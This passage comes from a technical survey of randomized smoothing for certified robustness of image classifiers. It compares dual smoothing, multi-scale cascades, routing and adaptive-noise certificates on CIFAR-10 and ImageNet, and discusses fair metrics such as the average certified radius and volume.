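The switches act as additional decision boundaries, which can run through the middle of a class. The small radius near them often reflects a weakness of the certificate, since the classifier may well return the same class at both noise levels. In that case, one could certify the image at both 0.5 and 1.0 and use the smaller radius, as long as the estimator provably avoids 0.25 within that distance. The switch between 0.5 and 1.0 would then no longer limit the radius, but this would require another round of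 sampling. Sun and colleagues instead use the plain minimum of R_σ and R_c.

Adding noise levels creates more switches between levels and makes it harder to choose the right one. With the pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 41.3% with levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It fell to 35.0% when Sun and colleagues added 0.75, although a perfect estimator could only have gained from the extra option. With just 0.25 and 0.5, it rose to 48.4%. Part of this rise probably came from lowering the estimator's own noise from 1.0 to 0.5.

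### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The tables give certified accuracy in percent. The rows with a fixed noise level and the first dual row use the same pretrained classifier with a diffusion denoiser. The last two rows compare the fine-tuned dual method with the cascade from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, which uses a fine-tuned denoiser.

| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2 |
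|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, pretrained | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
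|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, pretrained | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over the cascade of 15.6% and 20.0% at radii 0.5 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, and of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on ImageNet. In percentage points, the improvements are about 6 on CIFAR-10 and between 3 and 7 on ImageNet. The cascade does better at radius 0 on both data sets, and by 8 points at radius 2 on ImageNet.

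The dual method compares less favorably with fixed noise. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained version has lower certified accuracy than fixed σ = 0.5 at every radius where that level certifies anything, and lower than fixed σ = 1.0 from radius 1.25 upward. Fine-tuning lifts it above σ = 1.0 at large radii, but the fixed-noise classifiers were not fine-tuned. On ImageNet, a fixed level without fine-tuning beats the fine-tuned dual method at every radius in the table.

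The method produces a single classifier with reasonable results across the whole range. On ImageNet, it classifies 74.0% of the images correctly and certifies 17.0% at radius 2. A classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 matches its accuracy but certifies no images at radius 2, while one with σ fixed at 1.0 certifies more at that radius but classifies only 56.0% correctly.

If the estimator were perfect and its choices never limited the radius, the dual method would match or beat every fixed noise level at every radius. The gap below σ = 0.5 therefore measures how much the method loses through poor choices of level and small values of R_σ. Better estimators could reduce these losses without changing the theorem.

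### A cascade of fixed noise levels

The cascade doesn't require the noise level to stay constant around each input. It runs smoothed classifiers, each with a fixed level, say 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, starting with the highest. If one class has a probability above one half at σ = 1.0, the cascade returns that class and stops. Otherwise it tries 0.5 and then 0.25, and it abstains if no level gives a majority.

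Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k and returns class A. An attack can change this answer by lowering A's probability at σ_k to one half, or by giving another class a majority at a higher level, where the cascade would then stop earlier. The certified radius is the smallest of

σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A) and σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − p_j,B)

over all higher levels σ_j and all other classes B, where p_j,B is the probability of B at level σ_j. Each term is a standard certificate for a classifier with constant noise, so the minimum is sound. If A itself gains a majority at a higher level, the cascade uses more noise but still returns A.

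Suppose an image is classified as "cat" on 95% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.82 at that level, but no class has a majority at σ = 1.0. If "dog" receives 20% at σ = 1.0, it would need a shift of at least 0.84 to reach a majority, so the certified radius stays at 0.82. If "dog" receives 45%, a shift of only 0.13 might give it a majority, so the certified radius falls to 0.13. The cascade therefore works best when the high-noise classifier's wrong predictions are spread over many classes.

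Apart from sampling error, the cascade certifies at least as much as its highest noise level alone, because it returns the same answer with the same radius whenever that level has a majority. All its gains come from images on which the highest level would abstain. The table gives the original paper's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with the same fine-tuned denoiser in every row.

| Noise levels | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
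|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 |

Adding σ = 0.25 as a fallback to σ = 0.5 raises accuracy by 10 points and barely reduces the certified radius. The three-level cascade is 27 points more accurate than σ = 1.0 alone, but at radius 0.5 it certifies 40.5% of the images, while σ = 0.5 alone certifies 53.3%. This happens because the cascade tries the highest noise level first. An image with a majority of 55% at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of 0.13, and the cascade stops there, even if σ = 0.5 would have certified a radius of 1.0. Sun and colleagues criticize the cascade for this bias toward high noise.

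On ImageNet, *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports that cascading raises accuracy from 30.6% with fixed σ = 1.0 to 69.0%, without fine-tuning the denoiser. It also reports a rise from 12.6% to 14.6% at radius 2. With 10,000 samples, only σ = 1.0 can certify that radius, and the cascade uses this level exactly as the fixed classifier does, so something other than cascading must cause the second rise.

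Wrong majorities are the other weakness. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the pretrained system failed to reach a majority on 43.8% of images and gave a wrong class a majority on 7.6%. The cascade reduced the share without a majority to 5.0%, but wrong majorities rose to 14.5% because each additional level can produce one. The paper fine-tunes the denoiser to produce varied images when it cannot recover the original, so that wrong answers are spread across different classes. This reduced wrong majorities to 11.4%.

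One can also require a larger majority before stopping. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 50% to 60% increased accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.7% to 16.9%. The formula above is for a threshold of one half. (The appendix gives the general formula but prints a minimum where it needs a maximum, which would make every radius that depends on a higher level zero.)

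When each noise level has its own network, the cascade also needs those networks to agree. It classified 70.7% of images correctly with a separate network trained with Gaussian noise for each level, compared with 80.5% when all levels shared a pretrained denoiser and classifier.

The cascade takes only about 1.5 times as long as standard smoothing on average, because many images stop at the first level. An image that reaches the third level takes three times as long. The procedure divides the allowed failure probability by the number of levels visited so far, but that number depends on the samples. With three levels, the union bound therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.0018 rather than the intended 0.001. Dividing by three from the start would restore the 0.001 bound and hardly change the radii.

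### A sound version of the search for the largest radius

The appendix of *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* also analyzes a rule that is very close to the earlier searches for the best σ. It runs every level on a fixed list and returns the class with the largest standard radius. The certified radius is half the gap between the winner and its strongest rival,

R = ½ · (σ*Φ⁻¹(p*) − max σᵢΦ⁻¹(pᵢ,B)),

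where σ* is the chosen level, p* is the winner's probability there, and the maximum runs over all levels and all other classes B. Moving the input by one unit can lower the winner's score by at most 1 and raise the rival's by at most 1, which explains the factor of one half.

The rule shows how far the earlier certificates could overstate the radius in the 3,072-dimensional counterexample, which uses noise levels 0.45 and 0.5. At x₀, class A scores 2.01 at σ = 0.5 and class B scores 1.91 at σ = 0.45. The search would report a radius of 2.01, but the sound certificate gives 0.05.

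The loss is smaller when no rival class scores highly at any noise level. Suppose the winner scores 2.0 at σ = 1.0, and the best rival score is −0.6, from a class with a probability of about 0.8% at σ = 0.25. The certified radius is then 1.3. Small noise levels limit the radius because even a very unlikely class cannot score far below zero there.

The proof would also cover an exact search over a continuous range of σ, since the largest of any number of such scores still changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. But the search would need a bound on every rival at every level, and gradient ascent might not find the maximum. Even with a short list of levels, the rule always has to sample at each one, and it needs accurate estimates to tell close scores apart. The paper prefers the cascade for these reasons, although the largest-radius rule often gave better robustness with many samples.

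### Adapting in two steps

Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, the method of Lyu and colleagues in which a first noisy view of the image selects what a second step examines, gets its guarantee from differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, two views at levels σ₁ and σ₂ offer the same protection as a single view at level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

For example, two equally noisy views each need a noise level of about 0.71 to match the protection of a single view at σ = 0.5. The first view therefore uses part of a fixed noise budget, and the adaptation helps only if its benefit outweighs the harm from the extra noise in each view.

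A mask can reduce the protection that the second step needs against L∞ perturbations. If the mask keeps only a tenth of the image's values, an attacker can move them by only about a third of the L2 distance possible for the whole image. A mask does not help in this way against L2 perturbations, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the values that the mask keeps. Sun and colleagues note that the method does not extend to the L2 norm and that it lacks a flexible choice of noise for each input.

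### Routing between different models

The locally constant certificate allows a different base classifier at each noise level, so the estimator can act as a router that sends each image to one of several separately trained models, each with its own σ. The certified radius is still the smaller of the router's radius and the chosen model's radius.

Sun and colleagues tested this with one model for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. Replacing the pretrained models with stronger specialists improved the combined system, and only the router had to be retrained. The system cannot do better on an image than the model the router selects for it.

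Mueller, Balunović and Vechev used certified routing without randomized smoothing in 2021. Their system sends each input either to a robust network with a certificate or to a more accurate network without one. For an input sent to the robust network, the guarantee requires proof that neither the routing decision nor the network's answer changes under attack. They verify the routing decision deterministically, which avoids sampling error but scales poorly to large networks. Their design also allows only two models.

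A smoothed router avoids both limits. Sun and colleagues suggest that it could also choose between models with deterministic certificates, but they have not tested this. The routing decision would then hold with high probability instead of certainty, and images near a point where the router switches models would still receive small radii.

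## Measuring the gains fairly

Papers on these methods report gains in certified accuracy, average radius or volume, and a method can improve one measure without improving another. The size of a gain also depends on the restrictions placed on the baseline.

### Certified accuracy and the choice of noise level

Certified accuracy at a single radius is easy to interpret, but the ranking of methods can depend on the radius chosen. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) compare training methods for CIFAR-10 networks, all with the standard certificate. At σ = 0.5, plain training with Gaussian noise classifies 68.7% of the images correctly and certifies 23.7% at radius 1. CAT-RS, a method that trains differently on easy and hard images, classifies 62.3% correctly and certifies 38.5% at radius 1. Gaussian training has the higher certified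 accuracy up to radius 0.25 and the lower from radius 0.5 onward.

Many ImageNet results come from 500 test images, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A difference of one or two points between separately trained networks is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. If two certificates apply to the same classifier, comparing their radii image by image removes much of this uncertainty.

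Since the best σ depends on the radius, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over several noise levels at each radius. This suits a user who knows the radius in advance and can choose σ for it. But usually no single classifier achieves the whole curve. For Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, the curve starts at 81.3% with σ = 0.25 and reaches 6.0% at radius 2 with σ = 1.0. The σ = 0.25 classifier certifies nothing at radius 2, and the σ = 1.0 classifier gets only 51.5% of the images right.

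This curve is a demanding baseline for a method that chooses σ for each input, because the method has to cover all radii with one classifier. A single fixed σ is easier to beat, since it is bound to do badly at some radius. Ideally, a paper reports comparisons with both.

### The average certified radius

The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero and equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. It is popular because it gives one number per classifier. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences and found that seven claimed the best results based on this average alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

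They prove that a classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius if it gets enough samples. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always answers "ship" is right on 10% of the images. With 100,000 samples, each of those images gets a certified radius of 3.8σ, so the average over all images is 0.38σ. At σ = 2.25 the average is 0.86, higher than any CIFAR-10 average in their paper.

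The number of samples can also change which of two classifiers has the larger average radius. Sun and colleagues consider a data set with two equally common classes, and noise with σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the larger average radius with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the smaller with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the larger again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). With 100,000 samples, its average is about 1.9, while the other classifier's stays below 1.28.

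The reason is that Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. Increasing p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ to the radius, roughly as much as increasing p_A from 0 to 0.78. An image with p_A below one half contributes nothing to this measure, so a training method can neglect it without lowering the score.

Sun and colleagues tested this by neglecting hard images during training. They dropped images with low p_A from the training set, sampled the rest more often if their radius was larger, and searched for noise that still caused errors on easy images. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the average radius rose from 0.534 with Gaussian training to 0.844, the highest in their comparison, but accuracy at radius zero fell from 51.5% to 42.0%.

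The same bias affects comparisons between the methods in the earlier sections. Measuring the gradient adds at most 0.46σ to a radius, and it mostly helps images of middling stability. If an image's noisy copies are all classified correctly at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 adds 2.86 to its radius. A method that raises the noise for a few very stable images can therefore beat a tighter certificate on average radius without certifying any more images at a small radius.

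Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set when studies use different numbers of samples. If one classifier has more images than another above every p_A threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is better at any sample size. This comparison works for the standard certificate, where p_A and σ determine the radius. It cannot show the benefit of using a gradient or a second noise distribution, because these give different radii to images with the same p_A.

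### The volume of the certified region

Eiras and colleagues consider one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's. An ellipsoid is therefore superior to a ball of radius R if its shortest half-length is at least R. Often neither region contains the other, so they also compare volumes. Because volumes in high dimensions are extremely large or small, they report the geometric mean of the half-lengths, which is the radius of a ball with the same volume. They call this equivalent radius the proxy radius, and Hong and colleagues call it ALM.

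These measures behave very differently in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. Doubling half the axes of a ball of radius R leaves its L2 radius at R, because the other axes have not changed, but multiplies its equivalent radius by √2 and its volume by 2¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁴⁶². Increasing the original ball's radius by 1%, a negligible improvement, multiplies its volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³.

Volume ratios are therefore meaningless until one takes the d-th root. Pfrommer and colleagues report that their projection method's median volume is larger than ANCER's by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN, which correspond to factors of about 1.7 and 6.3 in equivalent radius.

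The equivalent radius can also rise while protection in the worst direction falls. If half of the ball's axes become four times as long and the rest shrink to half their length, the equivalent radius again grows by √2, but the L2 radius halves. In the UCAN paper, Hong and colleagues formally define certified accuracy at a given ALM as the share of images whose prediction holds for all perturbations up to that length, but an ellipsoid that isn't a ball doesn't guarantee this. Elsewhere, they correctly describe ALM as an auxiliary measure rather than a guarantee.

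Volume is even less informative for comparisons across norms. In Pfrommer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the median volume is 10^−4377 for standard smoothing and 10^−9573 for a method designed for L1 perturbations. These volumes correspond to an L2 radius of about 0.51 and an L1 radius of about 0.43. Almost all of the difference in volume arises because, in high dimensions, an L1 ball is far smaller than an L2 ball of the same radius.

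### When the extra volume is useful

Against an attacker who can use any L2 perturbation up to some length, only the shortest half-length counts, so the extra volume doesn't help.

The extra volume could matter for random perturbations, but a smoothed classifier hardly needs a certificate for these. In the example with half the axes doubled, a perturbation in a random direction stays inside the ellipsoid up to about 1.26R. But the classifier already adds much longer random noise to every image, so a random perturbation of length 1 or 2 makes little difference.

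A stronger case is an attacker who is limited to certain directions, as in the spam example, or who exploits directions that carry no information about the class. Even here, volume is only a rough substitute for checking whether the region contains everything this attacker can do. If the spam sender can change ten features, the certified region should be long in those ten, and length in the other features only inflates the volume. It is more informative to fix the set of possible attacks first and then count the inputs whose certified region contains it.

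### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison isolates the effect of a certificate only if both methods use the same base model and training, the same total number of forward passes (runs of the network), the same failure probability and the same threat model, meaning the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The baseline's σ should be tuned as carefully as the new method's settings. Both certificates must be sound for the classifier to be deployed.

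Training alone can produce larger gains than most of the certificates. In the figures above, CAT-RS certifies 14.8 points more than Gaussian training at radius 1, with the same noise level and certificate. Double sampling added 1.7 points at that radius when Li and colleagues held the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network fixed. If a paper changes both training and certificate at once, an improvement that came almost entirely from training could look like the certificate's effect.

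Even the choice of radius formula can change the certified radius substantially. With σ = 1, a top-class probability of 0.6 and a runner-up probability of 0.1, the standard certificate gives a radius of 0.25 and the two-probability formula gives 0.77. A method that estimates the runner-up probability should have a baseline that also estimates it.

The count of forward passes has to include those a method uses to choose its noise. For example, the extra time that Sun and colleagues' dual method takes would let standard smoothing draw 16,000 samples instead of 10,000, raising its cap from 3.20σ to 3.33σ. This gain is small, but so are many of the gains from tighter certificates. In *Position*, which questions whether certified robustness makes models secure, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers rarely compare resource demands. They ask that every comparison include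 memory, computing time and possible parallelism.

A method can seem to certify more inputs because its guarantee is weaker. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes a test that takes little compute, is calibrated on other images, and approves most inputs, leaving the rest to randomized smoothing. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this combination approves 72.4% of the images, while smoothing alone certifies 70.1%. The combination also needs fewer than half as many forward passes. But smoothing gives a guarantee for each image, whereas the test only limits wrong approvals to 5% on average over future inputs. The paper warns against comparing the two kinds of guarantee directly.

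If the baseline's σ is untuned, a method can show gains without any new idea. With Gaussian training, lowering σ from 1.0 to 0.25 raises accuracy at radius zero by almost 30 points. At large radii, any method that can raise σ will beat a baseline limited to low σ, as in the comparison by Alfarra and colleagues.

Relative percentages then magnify any remaining difference. Sun and colleagues' deliberately biased training raises certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 2.3% to 16.1%, a gain of 13.8 percentage points or an "improvement of 600%", but the classifier gets fewer images right than before. The baseline is always close to zero at large radii, so the largest relative gains appear where the fewest images are certified.

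If a certificate is unsound, the comparison is unfair even when it meets the other conditions. The certificate's figures can still serve as an optimistic baseline for another method. For example, Pfrommer and colleagues use ANCER without its memory, note that the resulting certificates are mathematically incorrect, and treat the volumes as an upper bound on what such methods could achieve.

### UCAN's improvement of up to 182.6%

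The headline figure of Hong and colleagues comes from CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 2.25, where UCAN with noise chosen for each image has a certified accuracy of 65% and the best of 15 earlier methods has 23%, a difference of 42 percentage points. In relative terms, this is the largest of 28 improvements in L2 certified accuracy on three data sets. The smallest is −8.6%, on ImageNet at radius 1.5.

UCAN's comparison with Cohen and colleagues meets several conditions for fairness. Both use 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, and UCAN's generator adds little computing time (27.4 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 27.1). The 65% figure refers to the L2 radius, not to volume, so the threat model is the same. The row for Cohen and colleagues appears to use the best of several noise levels at each radius.

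However, the base models and training differ. UCAN trains its classifier together with the noise generator, while the baselines include many other training methods and systems with separate denoisers. The 23% baseline comes from Wang and colleagues' method with stored regions, not from a classifier with fixed noise. No row shows UCAN's classifier with ordinary noise and the same training effort.

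The tables also contain two errors, neither of which affects the headline result. The row for Cohen and colleagues is identical for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the MNIST table seems to repeat the CIFAR-10 figures. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the table prints 67% for ANCER, but the improvements next to it follow from 77%, the figure Eiras and colleagues reported.

Because UCAN's certificate is unsound, even an offset that contains no information about the classes can inflate a radius. Hong and colleagues observe that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for high noise. Suppose the offset equals the image itself, so that the classifier sees 2x plus noise. Doubling the contrast makes noise at σ = 1 about as harmful as noise at σ = 0.5 would be to the original image, but UCAN's formula still multiplies Φ⁻¹(p_A) by 1. A perturbation δ of the input now moves the noisy copies by 2δ, so the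 provable radius for the deployed classifier is only half as large as the formula gives.

The 65% is not the certified accuracy of a deployable classifier, and the 182.6% is not a gain over one, regardless of what the real generator does.

### What a larger radius means in use

Cullen and colleagues point out that an L2 radius of 2 means little by itself, because all the other examples or none of them might lie within that distance, depending on the data set.

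A certificate describes how stable a prediction is, not whether it is correct. Certified accuracy does measure correctness, but it uses the true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. If someone has already altered an image, the system may misclassify it and certify the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not reveal whether an input has been attacked, and they warn of "security theater" if users believe otherwise. Attackers may also use published radii to guide their search for adversarial examples.

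This objection is correct as long as nothing limits the attacker. But if the perturbation is known to be shorter than r, a sound certificate of radius r at the received image shows that any attack has not changed the answer, because the clean original lies within r of that image and would have received the same one. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but note that the answer for both images can still be wrong.

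A larger certified radius is useful when the increase takes it past the size of a plausible attack. Raising the radius from 0.3 to 0.4 doesn't help against perturbations of length 0.5 because the radius is still too small, and raising it from 3 to 4 doesn't help because a radius of 3 already covers them.

### The methods side by side

The table lists the main methods and their reported gains, in percent of images unless stated otherwise. An asterisk marks results that are not comparable with the other gains in L2 certified accuracy because the guarantee is unproved, the measure differs, or there is no suitable baseline.

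| Method | What it measures or varies | Sound for the deployed classifier | Yardstick | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient certificate (Levine and colleagues; Mohapatra and colleagues) | Gradient of p_A | Yes | Certified accuracy | Marginal for L2, significant for L1 and one color channel* |
| Dipole smoothing (Levine and colleagues) | Opposite pairs of noise vectors | Yes | Certified accuracy | Modest, mostly at small radii |
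| Double sampling (Li and colleagues) | p_A under a second noise distribution | Yes | Best certified accuracy over three σ | 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet, averaged over radii |
| *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* | Distribution of class scores | Yes | Certified accuracy of the average score | Significant, but not compared with label counts* |
| Delattre and colleagues | Score function for each input | Not proved | Best certified accuracy over three σ | CIFAR-10, radius 1: 29.9 to 32.4* |
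| Projected smoothing (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Removes low-variance directions | Yes | Volume | Equivalent radius 2.5 times as large on CIFAR-10, similar L2 radius* |
| UCAN, one shape for all images (Hong and colleagues) | Spread of each pixel's noise | Yes | L2 and equivalent radius | Modest for L2, larger by volume, against σ = 1 only* |
| UCAN, noise for each image (Hong and colleagues) | Spread and offset for each pixel | No | Certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, radius 2.25: 23 to 65* |
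| Alfarra and colleagues | σ for each image | Only with a memory of earlier inputs | Best certified accuracy over σ | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5: 40.1 to 47.8* |
| Insta-RS (Chen and colleagues) | σ for each image, also in training | No | Average radius | CIFAR-10: 0.811 to 1.087* |
| ANCER (Eiras and colleagues) | Spread of each pixel's noise, for each image | Only with a memory of earlier inputs | L2 and equivalent radius | CIFAR-10, average L2 radius: 0.72 to 1.45* |
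| Súkeník and colleagues | Slowly varying σ(x) | Yes | Certified accuracy | None over constant noise at the average level |
| *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* | Cascade of fixed levels | Yes, with a slightly higher failure probability than stated | Certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, radius 0: 52.6 to 79.6 over σ = 1.0; none at radius 2 |
| Dual smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | σ held constant around each input | Yes | Certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5: 45.3, against 39.2 for the cascade and 57.0 for the best fixed σ |
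| Lyu and colleagues | Mask computed from a first noisy view | Yes | L∞ certified accuracy | Up to 1.6 points on ImageNet* |
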